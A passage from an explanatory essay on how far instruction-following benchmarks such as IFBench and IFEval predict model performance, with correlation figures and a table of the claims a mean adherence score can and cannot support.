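Even established tests cover only some kinds of constraints. IFBench includes constraints on the number of pronouns and of different coordinating conjunctions, but none on tense or negation. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints seem contrived, and that programs can't easily check many of the constraints people really use. Goldstein and colleagues add that IFBench and MOSAIC apply each constraint to the whole response and don't test whether required content is present. A user might instead want a response to discuss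 the risks of an eruption only in the second paragraph.

A narrow test can still be useful if its scores predict performance on other tasks. An eye chart, for example, is a good guide to how well someone will read a road sign. The evidence that adherence tests predict performance in this way is mixed. In Camassa and Shiller's study, IFBench scores correlated at 0.55 across 13 models with how often the models followed instructions for full responses, just short of statistical significance. The relationship for fixed answers was not significant. Qi and colleagues' results for 21 models also give a correlation of about 0.55, between IFEval scores and the share of solved problems that models solved again with constraints.

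A correlation of 0.55 means that one score accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. A high adherence score is therefore encouraging, but it isn't enough to choose between two good models for a different kind of work. Some of the correlation may come from general ability, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, which is another reason to report a rate for each constraint beside the mean over topic, pronoun, tense, negation and conjunction. With accurate checkers and a suitable sample of prompts, the mean can support some claims but not others:

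| Claim | Does the mean support it? |
|---|---|
| The model met this share of the five constraints in the test | Yes |
| It would do about as well on similar prompts with other topics, pronouns and tenses | Yes, within the margin of error, if the test sampled them |
| It meets these constraints more often than another model | Yes, if a paired comparison shows a clear difference |
| It met them because the prompt asked | Only with default rates for comparison |
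| It follows instructions about grammar | Only partly, without tests of other grammar constraints |
| It understands tense and negation | No, without tests that ask it to recognize and use them |
| It gives good or accurate answers | No, without a separate measure of quality |
| It follows instructions in general | No |

Bean and colleagues make a similar distinction for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of the ability to solve such problems but call for more care in treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

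How much the volcano score shows also depends on the model's intended use. A chatbot that teaches English grammar has to produce requested tenses and negative sentences, so the test resembles its real use much more closely. The chatbot's designers would still need to test the other structures their students are learning and check that the replies make sense in conversation.
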